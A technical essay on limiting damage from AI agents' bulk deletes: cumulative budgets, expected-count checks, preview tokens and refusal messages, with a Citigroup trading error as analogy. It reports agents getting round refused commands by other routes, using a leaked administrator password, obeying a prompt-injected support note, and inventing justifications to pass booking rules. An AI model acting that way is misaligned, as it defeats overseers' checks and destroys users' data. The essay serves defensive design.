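If an agent may delete up to 100 rows per call, it can stay within the cap on every call and still delete 4,000 rows in 40 calls. Programmers often delete large numbers of rows in small batches so that no transaction holds its locks for long, and an agent may do the same without trying to evade the cap.

A cumulative budget limits the total. The runtime records the time and the affected count of every operation that it commits. It allows a new one only if the sum of the affected counts in the last *W* minutes, plus the new count, is no more than the budget *B*:

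```
begin transaction
m = execute(statement)
spent = sum of counts committed in the last W minutes
if m <= C and spent + m <= B:
    commit
    record the time and m
else:
    rollback
```

With a cap of 100 rows per call and a budget of 500 rows per 60-minute window, the agent's first five calls bring the total to 500. The sixth would bring it to 600, so the runtime rolls it back, and 500 rows are lost instead of 4,000. The budget doesn't block the early calls because they look like ordinary work. It is therefore useful to combine a budget with a trash folder or a recent backup, from which an administrator can restore the rows lost before the stop.

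The budget should cover a rolling window, such as the last 60 minutes. If it resets at the start of each hour, an agent can delete 500 rows at 10:59 and another 500 at 11:00. Entra Connect's cap has a similar limitation. Microsoft notes that the synchronisation runs every 30 minutes, so the threshold amounts to the number of deletions in half an hour. At 500 per run, the tool could delete 24,000 accounts in a day without exceeding it. This hardly matters for a wrong filter, which marks all its deletions at once, but a script that mistakenly removed a few hundred accounts every half hour would stay below the threshold.

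Even with a moving window, an agent can gradually delete a large number of rows. A budget of 500 deletions an hour allows 12,000 in a day, a quarter of the `accounts` table. Applying several budgets together, such as 500 an hour and 1,000 a day, limits this. An agent that uses its full hourly budget would then reach the daily limit after two hours.

All agents working on the same data also have to share one budget. If an agent divides its task among ten helpers and each has its own budget, together they may delete 5,000 rows in an hour. Agents can also exceed the budget if the runtime keeps the total in memory, because a crash resets it to zero. The runtimes should keep the total in shared, permanent storage that no agent can change.

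Simultaneous calls can push the total over the limit. Suppose the total is 450 and two calls arrive together, each deleting 50 rows. Both read 450, calculate 500 and commit, which brings the total to 550. The runtime can prevent this by reserving rows in the shared record before it commits and releasing them after a rollback, or by handling destructive operations one at a time.

A budget will sometimes stop a legitimate job. An authorized person would have to grant an exception before the 9,000 unconfirmed sign-ups could be deleted, for example. The safest exception covers one job and has an end time, so the normal budget returns automatically. Turning the protection off for everything leaves the data exposed until somebody remembers to turn it on again.

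### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

An error at the bank Citigroup on 2 May 2022 shows what can happen when hard limits apply to each item but not to the total. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), investigated the error and fined the bank's London subsidiary a total of £61.6 million. The case is evidence about AI agents only by analogy, because a person made the error and the limits that mattered most were in dollars, but the mechanics closely resemble those of a bulk delete.

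The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes a trader who wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The order form had one field for the value of the basket and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the second field. One unit cost more than $7,000, so the system created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

The trader did check the size, in a field that normally showed the basket's value. But the data feed for the index price was down, so the system used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which was the trader's own entry of 58 million multiplied by −1. Apart from the minus sign, that was the number the trader expected. The check failed because the displayed value wasn't based on an independent price. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total, but the trader didn't look at them.

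The system limited orders with soft blocks, which a trader could override, and hard blocks, which a trader could not. The hard blocks checked each stock separately and stopped any order above $2 billion or 200 million shares. They stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion. The other 291 orders, worth $196 billion in total, were each small enough to pass.

The basket as a whole triggered a soft block set at $100 million. But without the price feed, the system couldn't calculate the total, so the warning stated only that the value could not be found. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader would have had to scroll to the bottom of a list of 711 messages to read that warning. The list displayed 18 lines at a time and mixed 65 messages about hard blocks with hundreds about soft ones. The trader overrode all the soft warnings with one click, without scrolling down. A final window then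 showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

The basket set off so many warnings because nearly every stock order in it was too large. Bulk errors often affect most items at once, so a separate warning for each item is a bad design. One line comparing the total with the limit would have been much easier to notice. But it would still have been only a warning, and the trader dismissed the final window even though it showed the total.

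Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the error, but the London desk had none. Both regulators concluded that such a block would have prevented the incident by cancelling the entire basket.

The bank's trading system rejected seven more orders, and an algorithm began to sell the remaining $189 billion. It was set to spread the sales over the day, so it divided each order into small pieces. Further controls suspended 242 of the orders during execution, at least 226 of them because of a limit on the rate of messages. The trader noticed an unexpected position in another system at 09:07 and cancelled everything at 09:10, about 14 minutes after the selling began. By then the bank had sold $1.4 billion of shares. An index of European shares had briefly fallen by just over 4 per cent, and the bank lost $48 million.

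The slow pace probably did more than any warning to contain the damage. Less than 1 per cent of the $189 billion had been sold when the trader intervened. Amazon made its tool remove servers more slowly for the same reason. If an agent deletes 100 rows a minute, a person has some chance to notice before it finishes, which a single `DELETE` doesn't allow.

Within two weeks Citigroup added a hard block to the London system at a total of $4 billion and lowered the limit for each stock from $2 billion to $250 million. The lower limit would not have been enough by itself, since 349 orders just below it could still add up to $87 billion. The limit on the total is almost 70 times the $58 million that the trader meant to sell, so an order 50 times too large would pass. An exact comparison with the intended $58 million would have caught an order like that too, but the system would have needed the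 figure from a source other than the field in which the trader made the error.

Limits also become less reliable when nobody oversees them. One of the trading system's controls suspended an order when a stock's price moved by more than a set percentage. The bank raised that percentage from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it until after the error two years later. According to the PRA, traders on a different system changed a maximum order value about 985 times in 14 months without the required approval, which they didn't know they needed. Of those changes, 31 were increases. An agent that can edit its own limit could also change it without approval, so the limit should be stored where the agent has no write access.

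The PRA also describes a runaway process at Citigroup in May 2021, which is a closer parallel to an agent stuck in a loop. A software fault produced about 600 orders a second for a single stock, and staff stopped it only after it had generated 1,066,493 orders. A control against duplicate orders should have caught them. But four months earlier, the technology team had switched off some checks it considered redundant, and a bug had disabled this one as well. The staff who monitored the algorithm received no alert because the disabled control couldn't send one. A limit on the number of orders per minute would have stopped the process within seconds if it had run separately from the controls the team switched off.

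## When the agent itself states the expected number

An exact count can catch errors that a cap lets through, but somebody has to supply the right number. One option is to ask the agent for it. For example, the tool for deleting rows could have a required `expected_count` field, and the runtime could roll back the delete if the number of rows deleted differs from that count.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether requiring the agent to state the expected number prevents losses. Kaya and colleagues come closest. They gave agents database tasks and recorded the damage, but they compared models, database systems and permissions. Depending on the model, between 1.9 and 12 per cent of the trials in their core tasks ended in a permanent loss. At a loss rate of 5 per cent, a test would need about 900 trials with a field for the expected number and 900 without it to have an 80 per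 cent chance of detecting that the field had halved the losses. It would also have to record how many correct deletes the field blocked.

Until somebody runs such a test, the evidence is by analogy, mainly from file-editing tools and version-number checks.

### Twelve or 1,340

The agent that has to delete Monday's 12 test accounts, but whose selector matches 1,340, can fill in the field in two ways. It can take the number from the user's message and state 12, in which case the runtime rolls the delete back. Or it can first run a query of its own:

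`SELECT COUNT(*) FROM accounts WHERE email LIKE '%test%'`

The query returns 1,340, so the agent states 1,340 as the expected number. The delete then affects 1,340 rows, and the runtime commits because the numbers match. Both numbers came from the same faulty selector, so they would have matched no matter how wrong the selector was.

Requiring the agent to enter an expected count encourages it to count first, as a careful database administrator does. This can help, because an agent that sees 1,340 may remember that the user said 12. But in that case the agent's own judgement prevents the loss, and the field only prompts it to think. If the agent copies the number into the field without comparing it with anything, the check can detect only a change in the data between the count and the delete, which is useful but not the field's purpose.

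Stating an expected count does not help when the agent has the wrong goal. In one task set by Kaya and colleagues, a support note contained a planted instruction, and some agents obeyed it and deleted the cancelled orders. When agents had the broader of two sets of permissions, this task accounted for 11 of the 21 cases of lost original rows on PostgreSQL and 10 of the 31 on MySQL. An agent that had to state a count would presumably have counted the cancelled orders, stated that number and deleted them all. The right expected count was zero, because the user had not asked for any deletion.

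### Where an independent number can come from

An expected number is independent of a selector if an error in the selector would not change the number. The likely sources of that number differ a good deal in how independent they are.

The best source for the expected number is usually the user's request or the ticket that describes the job, because a person wrote it before the agent wrote the selector. People miscount and tickets go out of date, but these errors are unrelated to the selector, so they rarely produce the same wrong number as a faulty selector. A bigger risk is that the agent misreads the text, for example by taking 12 as the expected number from "Delete the test accounts from the 12th". The runtime could require the agent to quote the words that contain the number, and check that those words occur in the user's own message. That wouldn't prevent every misreading, but it would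 reject a number taken from a support note or a web page.

Another system's records can be almost as good. The script that created Monday's accounts may have kept a log with 12 entries, and a personnel system can list the employees whose accounts should be deleted. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) does this for a customer-data migration from MCPMark, a benchmark for agents. Before the agent's SQL runs, a separate program reads the import records and works out the 200 customer rows that should result, with all their values. The agent's command then runs in a transaction that stays open while another program compares the actual changes with the expected ones. Any difference, including a change that a hidden trigger makes in an unrelated table, causes a rollback.

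The program compares the rows themselves because, as *Beyond Approved Actions* points out, a count can't distinguish two 200-row imports that differ only in one customer's name. This comparison is plainly better than counting when the source records are complete enough to support it, but often they aren't. For example, a log may record that a script made 12 accounts without listing them, which leaves only the count to check.

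Past runs give a range for the expected number. If a weekly clean-up has always removed between 8 and 20 test accounts, a count of 1,340 is obviously wrong, but a count of 13 that should have been 12 would not stand out. A one-off request has no past runs to compare with. Past runs can also contain the same error, so if the clean-up has used a faulty selector for months, a thousand deletions a week will look normal.

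A separate query is only partly independent when the same agent writes it. Counting the accounts that one developer created on Monday gives 12, which reveals the faulty selector because this query uses different columns. But if the agent has misunderstood which accounts the user means, it will probably repeat the misunderstanding in both queries. The second query can also reuse the faulty condition. If the agent counts the accounts it intends to keep, those whose address does not contain "test", and subtracts them from the total, it gets 48,000 − 46,660 = 1,340, the same wrong number as before.

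| Source of the number | Expected count | Result of the faulty delete |
|---|---|---|
| The user's message | 12 | Rollback |
| The log of the script that made the accounts | 12 | Rollback |
| Earlier weekly clean-ups | 8 to 20 | Rollback |
| A query by creator and creation date | 12 | Rollback |
| A count with the same selector | 1,340 | Commit |

An agent that has already seen a row count, such as 1,340, in a query result or an error message can copy it as its expected number. The runtime should therefore prompt the agent for the number at the start of the task, before the agent has queried the table, and store the answer where the agent can't change it.

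When a request contains no number, the agent needs a way to say so. If the expected-count field accepts only an integer, the agent has to invent one or count with its own selector. If the field also accepts "unknown", the runtime can apply a low cap or ask a person.

### Expected replacements in file-editing tools

Coding agents already use this kind of counting check. To change a file, the agent sends the text to find and its replacement. The search text is the selector, and the number of times it occurs in the file is the affected count.

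Roo Code's *edit_file* describes a tool that lets the coding agent state how many replacements it expects, in an optional field called `expected_replacements` that defaults to 1. The tool counts the occurrences of the search text before it changes anything, and returns an error if the count differs from the field. If they match, it shows the user a preview and waits for approval.

The default works well because the tool's developers set it, so the agent doesn't have to supply a number. If the search text occurs five times, the agent has to identify which place it means and include enough of the surrounding lines that only that place matches. Another Roo Code tool, `edit`, changes the first occurrence unless the agent sets an option to replace them all, so an agent that meant the fourth may change the wrong line without getting an error.

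The check gets weaker once the agent raises the expected number. Suppose an agent is renaming the variable `user` to `customer` in a program where the variable occurs three times and `username` occurs twice. If the agent has read the code and expects three replacements, the tool finds five matches and refuses. If the agent searched the file for "user" and found five, it states five, the check passes, and `username` becomes `customername`, which may break the program. The check failed in the same way with the test accounts.

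Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, used to have the same field with the same default. According to Gemini CLI's *File system tools reference*, its `replace` tool now has a yes-or-no field, `allow_multiple`. The default is false, which means the tool works only when it finds exactly one occurrence, while setting it to true makes the tool replace every occurrence.

The change appeared in a test version of 24 February 2026. The release notes, Gemini CLI's *npm @google/gemini-cli 0.30.0-nightly.20260224.544df749a* (2026), list it without giving a reason. They also list an entry about optimising the tool descriptions for Gemini 3, so one guess is that the developers wanted something simpler for the model to fill in.

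The table compares the settings for search texts with one, three and five matches.

| Setting | 1 match | 3 matches | 5 matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default in either version | Replaces 1 | Error | Error |
| `expected_replacements` of 3 | Error | Replaces 3 | Error |
| `allow_multiple` set to true | Replaces 1 | Replaces 3 | Replaces 5 |

With the yes-or-no field, an agent that knows there should be three replacements can no longer say so, and the tool can't detect too many or too few. This matters only if the agent had worked out the number from the code. A number that came from searching for the same text offered little more protection than "true", which can't be miscopied. The loss may be acceptable for source files, since Gemini CLI asks a person to approve each edit and programmers usually keep old versions. For a database, a field that distinguishes only "one" from "many" would treat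 12 and 1,340 alike.

### How file-editing checks fail in practice

Some of the reported problems come from automatic corrections meant to help. When the search text had several matches, an early version of Gemini CLI's tool could ask the model to refine it until only one remained. This satisfies the check, but the remaining match may be the wrong one. Gemini CLI (2025) dropped this correction for multiple matches in May 2025, and the tool has since returned an error immediately. The equivalent for a bulk delete would be a runtime that kept adding conditions to the selector until it matched 12 accounts.

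Approximate matching causes a similar problem. If Gemini CLI's tool can't find the exact text, it tries looser comparisons, such as ones that ignore differences in spacing. *fix(core): stop replace from editing the wrong similar block* (Yash1927, 2026), a proposal still open in May 2026, addresses two faults in these comparisons. Some could let the tool edit several places even with `allow_multiple` off, because a check covered only one of several routes to the same edit. That gap is easy to overlook in any tool with a fallback. The loosest comparison could also match a similar block of code with different names in it, so the tool would make exactly one replacement, but in the wrong function.

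Other complaints are about interruptions. In *Error*, a 2025 thread on the Cursor code editor's forum, a user reported that the editor had rejected an ambiguous search string. A second user blamed duplicated code in the file. Another wrote that these errors were so frequent that they shouldn't count towards the limit of 25 tool calls per request.

Reece (2025) was using the free version of Gemini CLI, with a lightweight model, when it got stuck in a loop trying to edit style sheets. It said it was struggling with exact matching and proposed to "bypass the strict matching issues" by reading the file, removing the old block itself and writing the whole file back. The tool for writing whole files has no match count, so a check on one tool gives little protection if the agent has another that can do the same thing. A database agent with a checked delete tool and an unrestricted SQL tool has the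 same problem.

Adding a field can itself cause errors. Armin Ronacher's 2026 post *better models worse tools* describes a coding agent called Pi, whose edit tool takes a list of replacements, each with an old text and a new text. Some models add fields that the tool doesn't define. The programmer Simon Willison, summarising the post, notes that newer Anthropic models do worse with this tool than older ones. Ronacher theorises that Anthropic trained the newer models on the edit tools of its own coding agent, Claude Code, so they handle unfamiliar ones less well.

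If he is right, a model might handle an unfamiliar `expected_count` field badly too. Developers can use constrained decoding to stop the model from generating anything that doesn't fit the tool's format. This can guarantee that the field contains an integer, but the integer can still be wrong.

### Version numbers written by the model

An agent that has the right number must still copy it correctly. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured how often models fail to do this and the consequences of those failures. They studied version numbers, so their results apply to counts only by analogy.

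The ShiftGuard benchmark contains sixteen operations on computer infrastructure, such as restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file or revoking an expired role. In each trial, a model receives the recorded state of one resource and outputs a proposed action, the resource's version and its confidence in the action. The true state may differ from the recorded one because another process can change the resource before the action takes effect.

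In one case, the model sees a data snapshot at version 17, which has passed validation, and proposes to promote it. If a later validation fails, the version rises to 18 and the promotion is no longer safe. In a paired case, only an audit update raises the version to 18, so the promotion is still safe.

Three small open models, Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma4-8B, each made 1,152 proposals. The researchers recorded them and replayed them on a PostgreSQL database under different guards, which are checks that run at the time of each write. Every guard received the same proposals, so differences between guards couldn't come from the models' behaviour. A separate program then examined the database and decided whether each write had been safe.

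Without a guard, 39.3 per cent of the decisions led to an unsafe write. A version guard, which works like Entity Framework Core's version check, reduced this to 4.9 per cent when it used the version the model had written, and to zero when it used the version the runtime had recorded while showing the row to the model.

More decisions also ended in a safe completion when the runtime held the version (41.7 per cent) than when the model stated it (37.8 per cent). If the model misstates the version of an unchanged row, the check blocks a correct action.

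The unsafe writes occurred when the model gave a wrong version number that happened to match the row's current version. Suppose the model is given version 17 but writes 18. If the validation then fails and the row moves to version 18, the versions match and the guard allows the promotion. If the model had copied 17, the guard would have blocked it.

The models differed widely. Phi-4-mini misstated the version it had seen in 43.7 per cent of its proposals, and 14.7 per cent of its decisions led to unsafe writes. Each model contributed a third of the proposals, so Phi-4-mini accounts for nearly all of the 4.9 per cent. The Qwen and Gemma models copied the version faithfully and stayed at or below 1.1 per cent. Llama-3.2-3B, which the researchers tested separately, misstated 36.5 per cent of versions and had an unsafe rate of 14.8 per cent. When they collected its proposals again on other hardware,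 the rate was 31.7 per cent.

The guard that relied on the proposal's version allowed no unsafe writes when tested with scripted proposals, which always contained the correct version. A developer who tests a stated count only with hand-written tool calls would likewise conclude that the check works.

Asking the models how sure they were did not help either. They put 87 per cent of their proposals in the highest of ten confidence bands, and their confidence distinguished safe actions from unsafe ones about as well as chance.

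The researchers ran these small models in compressed form, and today's leading models presumably copy a number from their instructions far more reliably. The Qwen and Gemma results show that even a small model can do it. But the runtime has already read the version, so there is no reason to depend on the model's copy.

Miscopying a count is less dangerous than miscopying a version. In the snapshot example, a conflicting change raises the version by one, so a guess that is one too high matches the new version. A miscopied count has no such tendency to match. If the agent writes 21 instead of 12, the faulty delete of 1,340 rows still fails, and so does a correct delete of 12. With an exact comparison, copying errors would mostly cause false alarms. With a one-sided limit such as PostgREST's `max-affected`, they could also cause losses, because an agent that writes 120 instead of 12 could delete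 108 extra rows without exceeding the limit.

The more serious difference is that the runtime can't always hold the expected count. It has a row's version because it has just read the row. It can also count the rows a selector matches, but the table doesn't contain the number that *should* match, which has to come from one of the independent sources.

### A preview that returns a token

A developer can still remove the copying. The delete tool becomes two tools. The first, `preview`, takes a selector and returns a count and a token, a long random string that stands for this particular preview. The second, `delete`, accepts a token and nothing else, so the agent can't send it a selector or a number:

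```
preview(selector):
    rows = identifier and version of every match
    token = new random string
    store token with rows, task and expiry time
    return number of rows, a sample of them, token

delete(token):
    saved = stored rows for token
    refuse if token is unknown, used, expired
        or from another task
    begin transaction
    current = lock and read the saved rows that still exist
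    if any row in current has a new version:
        rollback and ask for a new preview
    delete the rows in current
    mark token as used
    commit
```

If the agent miscopies the token, the runtime won't find it and will refuse the call. A garbled random token has a negligible chance of matching another token, whereas an agent that writes version 18 instead of 17 may still name a valid version. An agent with two previews open could still send the wrong valid token, such as the one for 9,000 unconfirmed sign-ups instead of the one for 12 test accounts. The runtime can prevent this by cancelling the old token whenever the agent requests a new preview.

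The list of stored rows is fixed, so the delete doesn't affect accounts that a colleague creates after the preview. If the developer turns one of the 12 test accounts into a real customer's account before the delete, its version no longer matches and nothing is deleted.

Rows that have disappeared need different treatment. In a case from *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026), a program read a batch of rows from a message queue, and another process deleted some of them before the program could update them. The database library checked that each update affected one row. When an update affected none, the library aborted the entire run before any message went out. The fix updated a row only if it was still pending, and treated zero affected rows as nothing to do. The sketch above likewise skips missing rows and rejects only changed ones.

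Row versions don't cover changes in other tables. If one of the 12 accounts receives an order after the preview, the account's own row may not change, and a cascade would delete the new order. Zheng and colleagues tested a very similar case, in which a job began using a file after the agent had read that the file was unused. The reference to the file was in another table, so the version guard allowed the deletion.

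They then tried two repairs. The first made the delete command search for references, which worked if the reference was already in place when the command started. But when the two operations overlapped, all 100 trials ended in an unsafe deletion. The second made both processes lock the file's row first, which prevented every unsafe deletion in both situations. In the accounts example, the program that adds orders would have to use the same locking.

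The preview and token guarantee that the agent deletes exactly the rows it previewed, but they don't correct a wrong selector. Suppose the agent previews `email LIKE '%test%'`, and this matches the wrong accounts. The agent receives the number 1,340 and a valid token, and sends the token back. The runtime finds every row unchanged and deletes all 1,340 accounts.

The remedy is to use the independent number at the preview. If the runtime already has the user's 12, it can compare that number with 1,340 and refuse to issue a token. The last column of the table is for the case where the user typed 12 into a separate field of the request, so the agent never handles the number. The selector is correct in the first two rows.

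| Problem | Count stated by the agent | Token alone | Token and the user's number |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent writes 21 instead of 12 | Blocks a correct delete | Deletes the right 12 | Deletes the right 12 |
| 300 matching accounts appear just before the delete | Blocks the delete | Deletes the right 12 | Deletes the right 12 |
| The selector matches 1,340, and the agent counts with it | Deletes 1,340 | Deletes 1,340 | Blocks the delete |
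| The selector matches 12 wrong accounts | Deletes them | Deletes them | Deletes them |

When no independent number exists, the sample of rows in the preview is the best remaining chance to notice the error, if the agent or a person reads it. The runtime should choose the sample at random. The newest ten accounts might all be Monday's, whereas ten random accounts out of the 1,340 would rarely include any of Monday's. If one of 13 matches is a real customer, a random ten would include that customer 77 per cent of the time. A sample is much less useful for large operations with few errors. If 90 of 9,000 selected rows are wrong, ten random rows have only about a 10 per cent chance of including any of them.

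## What agents do after a check refuses them

A rollback protects the data from one command, but the agent still has a task to finish and will usually try something else. The refusal is useful only if the agent then re-examines its selector. When the runtime rolls back the delete of 1,340 accounts, the agent can compare its selector with the user's request and notice that it left out Monday's date. If it can't find the error, it can ask the user which accounts to delete.

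Other responses leave the selector as it was. If the error message contains the affected count, the agent can send the same command again with 1,340 as the expected number. It can also split the delete into 14 calls of at most 100 rows and state the right count for each, and only a cumulative budget would stop this. Or it can add `LIMIT 12`, which in MySQL makes a delete stop after 12 rows. The count then matches, but the rows are an arbitrary 12 of the 1,340. If the database picked them at random, the chance that none was one of Monday's accounts would be about 90 per cent. An agent can do any of this without meaning to evade the check, if it treats the mismatch as an error in the format of its call.

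| Next step | If the agent may restate the count | If the runtime holds the user's 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Adds Monday's date to the selector | Deletes the right 12 | Deletes the right 12 |
| Asks the user | Waits for an answer | Waits for an answer |
| Restates the count as 1,340 | Deletes 1,340 | Blocked |
| Splits the delete into 14 calls | Deletes 1,340 | Blocked |
| Adds `LIMIT 12` | Deletes 12, mostly wrong | Deletes 12, mostly wrong |

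If the runtime holds the number, it should also accept that number only once. Otherwise the agent could repeat the limited delete and remove the accounts 12 at a time.

### Four ways to report a block

No published experiment seems to have tested how agents respond to a count mismatch. The closest evidence comes from ShiftGuard, in which Zheng and colleagues compared four messages that a model could receive after a version check or similar guard had blocked its action. They used only cases where a change to the resource had made the action unsafe, so every retry was a mistake. Four small open models responded to 1,839 blocks, and the researchers tested each block with all four messages.

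The least detailed message said that the version had changed and showed data from a replica, a copy of the database that may lag behind the original. A second gave the same reason but showed the true current state. The third also showed the true state, but gave a failed precondition as the reason. The most detailed message named the failed condition and gave the value found. The table shows how often each model retried the action.

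| Model | Version changed, replica data | Version changed, true state | A precondition failed, true state | Named condition and its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-8B | 43.3% | 9.8% | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.5% | 86.7% | 13.3% | 4.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 21.8% | 5.3% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All four | 48.2% | 26.6% | 5.2% | 1.6% |

Better data was enough to reduce retries for most of the models. Qwen almost stopped retrying once it received the true state. Llama, which accounts for about 85 per cent of the retries in the second column, hardly changed its behaviour until the message also gave the reason for the refusal, a failed precondition. A developer who doesn't know which kind of model will receive the message should therefore include both the current data and the reason.

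Naming the exact condition lowered the overall rate by only 3.6 percentage points, less than the five points the researchers had set beforehand as the smallest difference that mattered. They added the second message only after the first run, as a control to separate the effect of the data from that of the explanation.

Some of the retries after the least detailed message were reasonable given what the model could see. The retry rate was highest, at 81.9 per cent, when the action had already taken effect but the change was not yet visible. Restarting a job seems right if it still appears to have failed.

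If an agent may restate its expected count after a refusal, its retry can succeed. In ShiftGuard, the guard stayed in place, so retrying did not get past it. The experiment also included no cases where retrying was correct, so a model that gave up after every block would have had a perfect score. The results therefore can't show whether the fuller messages discourage correct retries.

A second experiment partly fills that gap. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) ran five Qwen models on simulated customer-service tasks, with a guard that checked every tool call against a formal version of the company's rules. In one condition, agents whose calls were denied received only a notice that the call had not run. In the other, the notice also included the broken rule and a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm an exchange.

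With the hint, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719. Agents also recovered more often, meeting the missing requirement and then carrying out the action in 48 of 526 denied actions (9.1 per cent), compared with 34 of 620 (5.5 per cent) after a bare denial. The share of tasks completed rose from 68.9 to 70.9 per cent, which could be chance. The low recovery rate suggests that a good message leads to a successful correction only some of the time, though a low rate isn't a failure in itself, since the rules forbade some of these actions outright.

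### Other routes to the same result

An agent whose command fails may also reach the same result with another command. Kaya and colleagues recorded several cases of this in their database study, again with small open models.

Elasticsearch, a search system that keeps its documents in collections called indices, by default refuses to delete indices by wildcard. It refused 14 such deletions in 13 of the trials with default permissions, all in tasks where the user wanted the staging area, a test copy of the system, cleaned up or reset. In all 13 trials the agents then deleted or emptied the same staging indices, in 12 of them by name. No protected rows were lost, because those existed only in the live system.

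The refusal added a step for the agents and seems to have changed nothing else. Overall, 11.1 per cent of Elasticsearch trials ended in a permanent loss, compared with 10.9 per cent for OpenSearch, a closely related system that allows wildcard deletions by default. The agents were probably right to continue, since the users had asked them to clear the staging area. The trials therefore don't show what an agent does when the wildcard itself is wrong.

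In another task, agents were told that the database's disk was 95 per cent full and asked to reduce its use. With restricted permissions, they could delete rows but not use `TRUNCATE` or `DROP`. In 6 of 36 paired trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL, an agent tried `TRUNCATE` or `DROP`, failed, and then deleted rows from the same table with `DELETE`. The researchers made this count after seeing their main results, so it is exploratory. The 36 are all the paired trials of the task, whether or not the database refused anything, so the share among agents that met a refusal may be higher.

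The workaround wasn't a good solution, because deleting rows doesn't normally shrink a table's files on either system. But it is an improvement for a counting check, because a `DELETE`, unlike a `TRUNCATE`, gives a usable count. Blocking `TRUNCATE` therefore makes sense if a counting check also covers the `DELETE` that may follow, since otherwise the block only changes which command the agent uses.

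Some agents instead tried to log in as a different user. In a task where the agent's account was not allowed to remove a table, agents tried guessed names such as "admin" or "root" in 127 of 288 trials, without success. The researchers had also left an administrator's password in one of the application's tables. Across the main trials with restricted permissions, 106 agents saw the password and 24 used it, 23 of them after a refusal. Most used it to change a table's structure as the user had asked, but two caused permanent losses.

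A limit attached to one database account would not apply to an agent that switched accounts, but a counting check in the runtime would, as long as every route to the database went through the runtime.

### When a list of names helps

In the Elasticsearch trials, agents responded to the refusal by replacing the wildcard with a list of index names. This is an improvement when a person or program can check the list. An index's name usually indicates what it contains, and the list may be short, so an index from the live system would stand out. Like any frozen list, it also can't grow before the delete.

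For the test accounts, a list may be no better than the selector. The agent can run this query:

`SELECT id FROM accounts WHERE email LIKE '%test%'`

The agent can then send the 1,340 account numbers to the delete tool. The command now lists every row, and the length of the list matches the affected count, but the same customers lose their accounts because the list came from an earlier query that used the faulty selector. Nobody can tell from a number such as 20817 whether it belongs to a test account.

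The source of the identifiers matters, just as the source of an expected count does. If Monday's script logged the identifiers of the 12 accounts it created, the agent can copy them from the log without using the selector.

The runtime can detect a simple repetition by saving the identifiers that the refused command matched and comparing them with those matched by the agent's next attempt. If both cover the same 1,340 rows, the agent has changed the form of the command but not its effect. The runtime shouldn't reject every such attempt, because in the Elasticsearch trials the same set was probably the right one. Showing the list to a person would make more sense. Nobody seems to have tested this suggestion.

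### What the error message should contain

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) compared its own guard with others that gave agents little guidance, and found that agents under those other guards often repeated the same blocked call. The *MENTOR* guard enforces written procedures, such as a company's rules for booking travel. If an agent tries to book a train before checking the distance, the guard's message quotes the rule and suggests calling the distance check next. If an argument breaks a rule, the message can suggest a permitted value.

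A counting check must not suggest a value that would make a refused call pass. For the refused delete, that value is 1,340, and giving it to the agent would show it how to defeat the check. There is some reason to think an agent would use it. Even without a guard, the agents in the travel tasks often invented an "urgent reason" to book business class, which the rules allowed only with such a reason.

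Sankar and colleagues handle this problem with a separate tool that searches for a permitted version of a denied call. It may make only edits that preserve the user's intent. For example, if an account has spent 60 of its 100 units and the agent tries to spend 70, the tool can propose 40, but only if the task allows a smaller amount. Under the equivalent rule for a bulk delete, the agent may change the selector but not the expected count.

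Under that rule, a message could look like this:

```
Delete rolled back. No accounts were deleted.
The user asked for 12 accounts. This selector matches 1,340.
Compare the selector with the user's request.
Ten matches chosen at random: ...
Next step: send a corrected selector, or ask the user.
The expected count stays at 12 for this task.
```

The opening line matters because an agent that thinks some rows are already gone may try to delete "the rest". The sample serves the same purpose as the true state in ShiftGuard's messages, because it shows the agent customers whose addresses contain "contest". The instruction to compare the selector with the request gives the agent a reason for the block and a next step. The idea that these features would help with counts is an inference from the version experiment.

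When a check refuses an operation, it should show the agent the affected count but keep the expected number fixed. Hiding the count so that the agent can't copy it gives little protection, because an agent that can query the table can count the matches itself. The count is also a useful clue to what went wrong. If the expected number is 12, a count of 1,340 suggests a missing condition, 13 suggests one stray row, and 0 suggests a misspelled value. If the agent supplied the expected number and miscopied it, writing 21 for 12, the runtime can accept a correction when the agent quotes the words in the user's message that contain the right number. Otherwise a person should decide.

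The refusal message shouldn't state that the selector is wrong, because the data may have changed or the user may have miscounted. For the same reason, it should offer the agent the option of asking the user. The template in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) lacks this option. It lets the agent either refuse the task or propose a new call, which the guard checks again, and neither is right if the user meant 13 accounts.

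Developers can also give the agent standing instructions. Those in *SHE* (2026) prohibit retrying a blocked action "through another tool or route". Taken literally, that would rule out deleting the staging indices by name, even though that deletion was probably correct. The instruction also works only if the model follows it, so it can't replace a check on every route.

### When to involve a person

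Each new attempt gives a wrong selector another chance to match the right number of rows. Suppose, for illustration, that each faulty correction has a 5 per cent chance of matching exactly 12 rows. The chance that at least one passes is 14 per cent after three attempts and 64 per cent after 20. If the target of 12 is available to the agent, the risk may be higher, because the agent can keep adding conditions until the number fits.

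Several guards limit the number of attempts. The guard in *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its screen, returns a short explanation after each block and ends the task after a fixed number of retries. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a guard that permanently blocks the call and alerts a person once the retry limit is reached.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a mode in which a classifier reviews each tool call and blocks the risky ones. After repeated blocks, Claude Code eventually asks the user for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a page on a personal website, gives the threshold as three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and says that if no user is present, the run stops instead.

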